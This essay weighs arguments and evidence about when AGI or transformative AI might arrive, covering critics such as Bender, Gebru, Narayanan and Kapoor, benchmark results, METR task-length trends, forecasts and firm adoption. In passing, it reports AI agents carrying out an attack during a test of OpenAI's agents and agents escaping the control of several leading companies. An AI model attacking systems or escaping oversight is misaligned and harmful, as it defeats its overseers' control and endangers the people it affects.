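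A system can be general and still be testable. A computer chip can run any program, and manufacturers test chips successfully because each instruction has an exact specification. A chatbot has no such specification, so its testers have to sample from an unlimited range of uses. They can still look for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but failing to find one may mean only that they tried the wrong prompts. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test of OpenAI's agents. The testers had not foreseen all the conditions in which the agents would operate, which is the kind of situation one would expect from Gebru and Torres's argument.

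The argument that AGI cannot be forecast also depends on the premise that a forecast is useful only if people can tell whether the event has happened. The AI Now Institute asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived and finds the available tests narrow and vague. The builders' own definitions of AGI differ greatly. Globaia quotes one that requires a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings", and another that requires only the mental abilities of "a smart, well-educated human". In a January 2026 article, Bender extends the complaint to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. She writes that the people who coined it needed a label to unite several unrelated projects in a grant proposal, and that people now apply it to everything from chess programs to tools that predict the shape of proteins.

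Sixteen researchers, among them Mitchell and Salvaggio, developed the case against AGI as a research goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps":

- **Illusion of consensus:** people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science:** when the goal is vague, almost any experimental result can count as progress towards it.
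- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as a technical question, although it depends on what people value.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field pursues.
- **Generality debt:** developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** the people a system will affect, and experts from other disciplines, have little say in its goals.

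They recommend multiple specific goals and wider participation in choosing them. They do not argue that very capable AI is impossible or distant. Their example of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, should make sceptics cautious too. They write that researchers neglected it for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better rather than abandon it. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's group admits that it cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but thinks the word has attracted too much hype for careful definitions to rescue it.

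The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a reasonable objection to making it a research goal, but a weaker objection to forecasting it. People disagree about when adulthood begins, yet anyone can predict that a healthy child of ten will be an adult in 15 years. A forecast that uses a vague term can still give a rough date, though not a precise one. Vagueness also weakens sceptical forecasts as much as optimistic ones. AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If the term has no settled meaning, those researchers were not all predicting the same thing.

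### Three definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote three working definitions that measure different things. The table applies them to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026.

| Definition of AGI | What would meet it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Better results than people in most paid work, with little supervision | Not shown |
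| François Chollet, who created the ARC tests: AGI exists when nobody can devise tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI | Repeated failure to devise such a test | Undecided |
| An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, reported in 2024: systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Company accounts, or a judgement about future profits | Not met by earnings so far |

OpenAI's charter sets the condition for AGI that is hardest to check, because no test covers most paid work. The available evidence suggests autonomy is still a problem. In September, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

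AI systems clearly did not meet Chollet's definition in March 2026, when his organisation released a test that people could pass and the best systems almost completely failed. Astra has since done well on the test, so it no longer shows that AI falls short of the definition. Someone may be able to devise another test that does, and nobody can prove otherwise.

As for profit, Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's yearly revenue was running at nearly $70 billion before any costs. The wording "can generate" leaves room to argue about future profit. The definition also has little to do with intelligence, since a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising could meet it and a brilliant system given away for free would not.

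### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

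The foundation got the two figures by using different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened. The foundation's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing long sessions. The choice of harness changed the same model's score on the same test by 37 points.

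The foundation rightly uses the lower figure to compare Astra with earlier models. The higher figure is a better guide to what someone can accomplish with OpenAI's full product. It matters to anyone worried about misuse, because attackers also use the best software they can get. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had doubted whether the ARC tests would do more good than harm, because they expected companies to chase high scores for publicity.

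FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 percent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The comparison with 2025 is inexact because the problems changed, but corrections on that scale cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5 to 98 percent.

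These results are strong evidence against the idea that progress had stalled in 2025. They also greatly weaken the old explanation that models score well by exploiting telltale words. BERT could do this because its test offered only a few possible answers, whereas a FrontierMath problem usually has an exact answer that is very hard to guess. Outsiders still have some reason for caution, because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Critics of corporate capture worry about arrangements much like this one.

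Neither result shows that Astra can do most of what people do. AI Now had complained that FrontierMath and similar tests cover only clear, closed-ended questions and so are a poor guide to whether AI will cure cancer. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this complaint because the player has to discover the goal, but each game still has a definite solution. Much paid work has no agreed solution, and part of the job is deciding what to do. How long AI systems can work without help and how much firms use them are more direct evidence about that kind of work.

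### Bender, Hanna and Gebru since the summer of 2026

Bender, Hanna and Gebru have not publicly revised their position in response to the results and incidents of 2026. In September, the German magazine t3n reported in *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026) that Bender and Gebru were warning against breathless hype about superintelligence. That month, Bender and Hanna devoted *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to Sam Altman's claim that humanity was already in "the Singularity", which usually means a period in which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. After the midterms, in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), they criticised leading Democrats for drawing closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups, whose members they called grifters.

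Gebru discussed the industry's talk of superintelligence two days after the election, on a podcast by the journalist Gil Duran. Duran (2026) reports in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* that she again compared the industry to a cult and described environmental damage from data centers that she considers unnecessary.

Bender stated the shared position most fully on 7 November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). She said that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem tell the same story, because both believe companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. She called this a fantasy that helps sell the technology. Her description fits some predictions of superintelligence, but not the narrower fear of AI agents that break into computer systems.

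## Forecasts and deployment data on how near transformative AI is

Forecasters have data on the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, how many firms use AI and what those firms produce. They still disagree by about 20 years on how near transformative AI is.

### Long, unknowable or beside the point

Critics of short timelines often treat three claims as one: that transformative AI is decades away, that nobody can know when it will come, and that the date is the wrong thing to argue about. The first two can conflict, because someone who believes the date is unknowable has no grounds for saying it is far off.

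The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that AI's economic effects will take decades. Their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test can settle the question. The two views are compatible because economists can measure productivity without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

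Emily Bender comes closer to arguing that the date is the wrong question. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published after Jacob Coxon's resignation, argued that the real reply to predictions of extinction is to challenge their framing rather than their numbers. It quoted Bender's complaint that journalists believe industry insiders and confine critics to a "sceptics box". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacked the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", but he also urged the industry to stop assuming that it had to.

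Many laws are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. But some decisions depend on the timing. A student considering ten years of medical training needs at least a rough forecast, and so does a legislature deciding whether safety rules can wait until 2030.

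### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades. They compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They adapted an older theory that divides the spread of innovations into stages. The table follows slides that Narayanan presented to a World Bank conference.

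| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation: companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | A product has to work reliably, not just most of the time |
| Adoption: people begin to use the products | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and risky uses call for caution |
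| Diffusion: organisations and institutions adapt | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Progress at one stage does not remove the obstacles at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions, and they cannot use a tool that invents precedents. Many people may also try a product without using it much. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive.

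Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary of the essay that its argument draws on two centuries of general-purpose technologies. In the standard example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

The early stages also need results from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. After about 20 years of development, the cars could not yet drive in snow, because Waymo had to test each improvement on real roads. Narayanan expects most AI to develop more like the cars, now that models have learned what they can from the internet and must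 learn by doing.

On this theory, the economy would change slowly even if laboratories made rapid progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, or less so because of the next breakthrough. A rapid and lasting jump in productivity would count against their view, but a test score would not.

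The same guide contains an example that partly counts against them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, and use rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a success for product design, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption with one software update.

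*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Electricity could not redesign a factory or train its workers, but a capable AI agent might do some of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. Their reply is convincing for hospitals and airports, but less so for a new company that builds its whole business around AI in a lightly regulated industry.

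### Bender and Hanna's view, and the changes of 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, "We're not AI skeptics." He regards AI as a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution and wants governments to help it spread through training and better infrastructure. Bender and Alex Hanna, who are skeptics, think companies have oversold systems that understand nothing, and they encourage readers to resist them. If reliable software replaced half of a hospital's clerks, it would contradict Bender and Hanna's prediction about jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor would consider it an ordinary case of diffusion.

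The two pairs share some political views. In one of his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence. But some critics of the industry also reject his vocabulary, as the education writer Audrey Watters did in a November talk published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their framework in 2026 but changed what they emphasise. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May, separates their economic argument from their argument about danger. They argue that slow diffusion protects workers from sudden change, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. They want governments to invest in stronger defences for hospitals, schools and power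 grids, because rival developers usually match the leading models within months. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

Narayanan and Kapoor no longer base their predictions about jobs on slow adoption alone. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they accept that programmers adopted AI exceptionally fast and argue that programming jobs survive because the work has three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for the customer. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they think better models alone will not automate the other two.

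Their most important qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, but they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan stated the condition prominently, saying his framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurred. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

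In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*, based on two case studies in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they suggest that judgement was harder for the agents than programming.

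### METR's task-length measure

The best-known evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that estimates a system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

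GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are close to four months.

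A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to get there from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, this takes about 13.5 months, so AI systems would reach a month of work around May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes nearly 24 months, until about March 2028. Both dates could be too late, because 16 hours was a lower limit for Mythos Preview.

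Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the horizon at 80 percent reliability was about one-fifth as long as at 50 percent. If that ratio held, systems would need 2.3 more doublings to do month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent. They would reach that point around February 2028 at the faster pace and July 2029 at the slower one.

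METR warns against relying heavily on such calculations. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this calculation starts at the edge of what METR can measure. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Even a 20 percent cut is a small change, equal to a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at the faster pace.

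Interpreting the horizon is a bigger problem. METR explains that a 16-hour horizon does not mean a system can work unattended for 16 hours, or that it can do most things a person does in two working days. The tasks have clear criteria for success, unlike much paid work. METR's human testers also knew little about each task beforehand, and an employee who knows a company's software would often need less time than they did.

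The trend is strong evidence about the invention stage and weaker evidence about products, and it does not measure diffusion. Even if a system could complete a month's worth of programming in 2027, most firms could still be working out how to use it in 2035.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of "AGI" differ partly because each forecaster has a different event in mind.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
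|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes several set tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
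| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where the public makes forecasts, and about 1,800 people had answered each question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI.

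The institute asks about every desk job, while Kokotajlo's forecast covers one occupation at one kind of company. Someone could expect his event in 2028 and the institute's in 2047 without contradiction, although Kokotajlo himself expects much less time between them. The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its panel thought about 80 percent likely. That implies a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so the panel is more sceptical than the dates suggest.

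None of these forecasts is very secure. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only about three months, partly because they had shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. All the forecasts in the table predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

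Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities and describe their account as the median outcome. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the world in 2027 would be much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think the result depends on political choices that nobody has made yet.

### What firms and programmers do with AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI. The share that answered yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If that pace of half a point a month continued, half of American firms would be using AI by about spring 2031. Adoption often speeds up once a technology catches on, so this could happen sooner. But the survey doesn't distinguish a shop whose owner asks a chatbot for advice from a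 company that has reorganised itself around AI.

Large companies are adopting AI faster, but without much visible profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Spending on AI has grown much faster than either figure. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year in 2025 and had roughly tripled by September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. Existing customers must therefore be using AI far more intensively, which the Census question does not measure.

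Software is the best place to test the diffusion theory, because adoption is high and regulation is light. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

In a simple model of how this could happen, a release requires coding and other work, such as testing and deciding what to build, and AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8. Releases would rise by 30 percent if coding had originally taken about 36 percent of the time. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. The model supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the three layers only as long as AI agents do not become good at the other work, including testing, which is easier to automate than deciding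 what customers want.

The laboratories report much larger changes in their own work, but outsiders cannot fully check their figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings by its own models. Neither number measures whether the company finishes its work sooner.

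OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI per day. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the figure rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became Astra. The chart shows that researchers wanted the tool, but it does not measure how much more research they completed.

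Company demonstrations need the same caution. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still counted the demonstration as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

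Layoffs are also poor evidence of what AI can do. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026 and gave AI as the main reason. Its chief executive said AI generated 65 percent of new code. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in the augmented reality division, across various roles. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

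In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement across the workforce, but young workers may be an exception. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Firms may be changing whom they hire before they dismiss anyone, and national unemployment figures would be slow to show that.

### Earlier predictions

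In most cases, AI has become more capable than sceptics predicted, but society has responded more slowly than people who expected rapid change thought it would.

The magazine n+1 was wrong to predict in 2025 that AI progress would stall. The leading score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend since 2024. The magazine also predicted that the financial bubble would burst, which had not happened by late September, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

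Narayanan made a similar mistake at the end of 2024, when he said that models had stopped getting significantly "bigger and qualitatively better" since GPT-4 (ABC News, *In 2024, artificial intelligence was all about putting AI tools to work*). Epoch's index had already risen from 126 for GPT-4 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 that December. He was right, though, that companies were turning their attention to products.

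He and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs money, but many people are glad to give, so the result weakens the prediction without clearly refuting it. The pair's claim in the 2025 guide that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" has held up less well. In the following year, agents escaped the control of several leading companies, which had the money and the motive to prevent it.

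Their economic forecast has held up so far. Derek Thompson, a writer who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, acknowledged that by May 2026 GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. But 18 months is too short to severely test a theory that predicts change over decades.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, the profession is still growing. Narayanan admits that this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task, so the example supports his theory of diffusion more than doubts about AI's abilities. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic claimed that AI was writing a little over 80 percent of code, and only at Anthropic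 itself.

Kokotajlo has the best-documented record among people with short timelines. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Few people on either side publish such detailed forecasts and grade them, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about much of the field, does. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed eight years earlier.

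Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a leading company has an AI that surpasses the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. OpenAI has set the same month as its target for an automated AI researcher.

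## Arguments about motive and an experiment on distraction

Critics who think the date of AGI is the wrong thing to argue about usually want to discuss how predictions of AGI benefit the people who make them. AI ethics researchers say that talk of AGI sells AI, that it expresses an ideology descended from eugenics, and that it distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. Outsiders can only infer motives from behavior, but researchers can measure distraction because it is an effect. Two political scientists have tested part of the distraction claim on 10,800 people.

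### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute sets out the marketing claim in "The AGI Mythology", a chapter of *Artificial Power*. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con*. In a 2023 article they had already called warnings of extinction "end-of-humanity hype". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that train the largest models depend on investors and governments to keep paying for chips and data centers.
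2. Investors and governments will pay more if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first will gain enormous power.
3. Warnings that AGI could destroy humanity also help, because they too describe AI as immensely powerful.
4. Companies therefore talk about AGI in order to attract money and political support.
5. The public should not treat this talk as evidence that AGI is near.

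AI Now's best evidence is about money. The term "AGI" dates from 1997, when it distinguished broad intelligence from "expert systems", programs that follow rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s. Brian Merchant wrote in a study for AI Now that it became "central to their marketing efforts". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded a company to build safe superintelligence. By March 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, although it had no product.

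Proponents of AI can also use the promise of AGI to answer objections. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. AI Now describes this reasoning as a bet that AGI will solve it for them. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, which shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to fund a promise of general AI that may not be achievable.

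This evidence supports the first three steps, but not the fourth. A person who sincerely expected AGI would say the same things and raise the same money. Distinguishing sincere belief from a sales pitch requires looking at people who have nothing to sell, or who lose something by speaking.

Many people who warn about AGI do not work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. The idea is also older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The marketing claim therefore doesn't explain where the belief came from. But outsiders are not always independent. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind.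 AI Now could also reply that outsiders help the industry unintentionally, since it says that people who fear AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development.

Some company leaders have played down the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Both complained that speculation about the future was taking attention from present problems. If predictions of doom reliably helped sales, we would not expect executives to discourage them.

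The marketing claim is a poor explanation for employees who resign to warn the public, especially Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. If OpenAI had regarded every warning as free advertising, it would have had no reason to discourage them. But a company could welcome its chief executive's general remarks about future AI and still want to suppress an employee's specific complaint about a current system.

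Delaying a product is stronger evidence that a company is sincere about safety when the delay costs it more money. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and released it that November. OpenAI was not yet selling its models, so it lost little, and the announcement brought it a great deal of publicity. Companies also withdraw products for reasons unrelated to AGI, as Google did in February 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline because it was producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The best evidence of sincerity would be a long delay that let competitors take customers. Dario Amodei's call for a global slowdown in September 2026 is weaker evidence, because a company loses less if its rivals have to slow down too.

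The marketing claim is therefore most plausible for executives who are raising money, and much less so for academics and for staff who resign.

Regulation could still favour established firms even if every warning were sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. Sincere campaigners could similarly win a compulsory safety audit that suits large companies. If the audit cost $10 million, a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 20 percent.

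Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small firms. California's SB 53 and Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah both place their heaviest duties on large developers. Bernie Sanders's proposal to make developers get permission before they build anything advanced would be more likely to favor large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and wait for approval.

The largest companies have not consistently asked for strict rules either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, 15 months after Sam Altman had signed the statement on extinction. This counts against Marc Andreessen's theory that the warnings were a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. It fits AI Now's theory better, because the bill would have imposed obligations on OpenAI that the statement did not.

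### The TESCREAL thesis

Profit does not easily explain why anyone set out to build AGI in 2010 or 2015, when they could expect no revenue from it for years. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the explanation is an ideology. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. The definitions below condense those in Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a critic.

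| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to give themselves much longer lives, higher intelligence or new senses |
| E | Extropianism | Perpetual progress will lead to "posthuman" minds and the settlement of space; this was the first organised transhumanist movement |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines more intelligent than people will arrive fairly soon and transform the world |
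| C | Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology, and some will live as software |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason and make decisions much better |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. Its main steps are these:

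1. Transhumanism grew out of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.
2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share many of its members and hopes.
3. People from these movements founded and funded the companies that set out to build AGI.
4. The prejudices of the old eugenicists are still widespread among them.
5. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition, and it harms people whom eugenicists considered inferior.

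In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises the evidence, which comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton started the first in the 19th century. His followers encouraged some people to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. One link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

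For the third step, Torres points to Tallinn's investment in DeepMind and to the founding of OpenAI by Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others. Gebru and Torres estimate that a group of current and former billionaires has given tens of billions of dollars to the movements.

The evidence of prejudice is mostly quotations. Bostrom once claimed in an email to an Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He has since apologised for the email and repudiated it, though Torres objects that he did not retract the claim itself. In an academic article, Bostrom also listed as a possible existential risk that less intellectually gifted people might have more children than others. Gebru and Torres add that people in these movements talk constantly about IQ, which also obsessed the first eugenicists. These examples show that some prominent members have held such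 views, but not how many others share them.

Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. The thesis is strongest as an account of how the race began, because the early founders and donors did talk about AGI in these terms. The thesis explains less about the race since ChatGPT, because a company with no ideology would now have good commercial reasons to join.

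#### Opponents under one label

Brennan's main objection is that TESCREAL groups bitter opponents, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andreessen, together. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions outsiders find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant, Brennan suggests, would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, but calling both parties "liberal democrats" would not tell the peasant what they were fighting about. Brennan also complains that Torres usually writes as though anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs holds them all.

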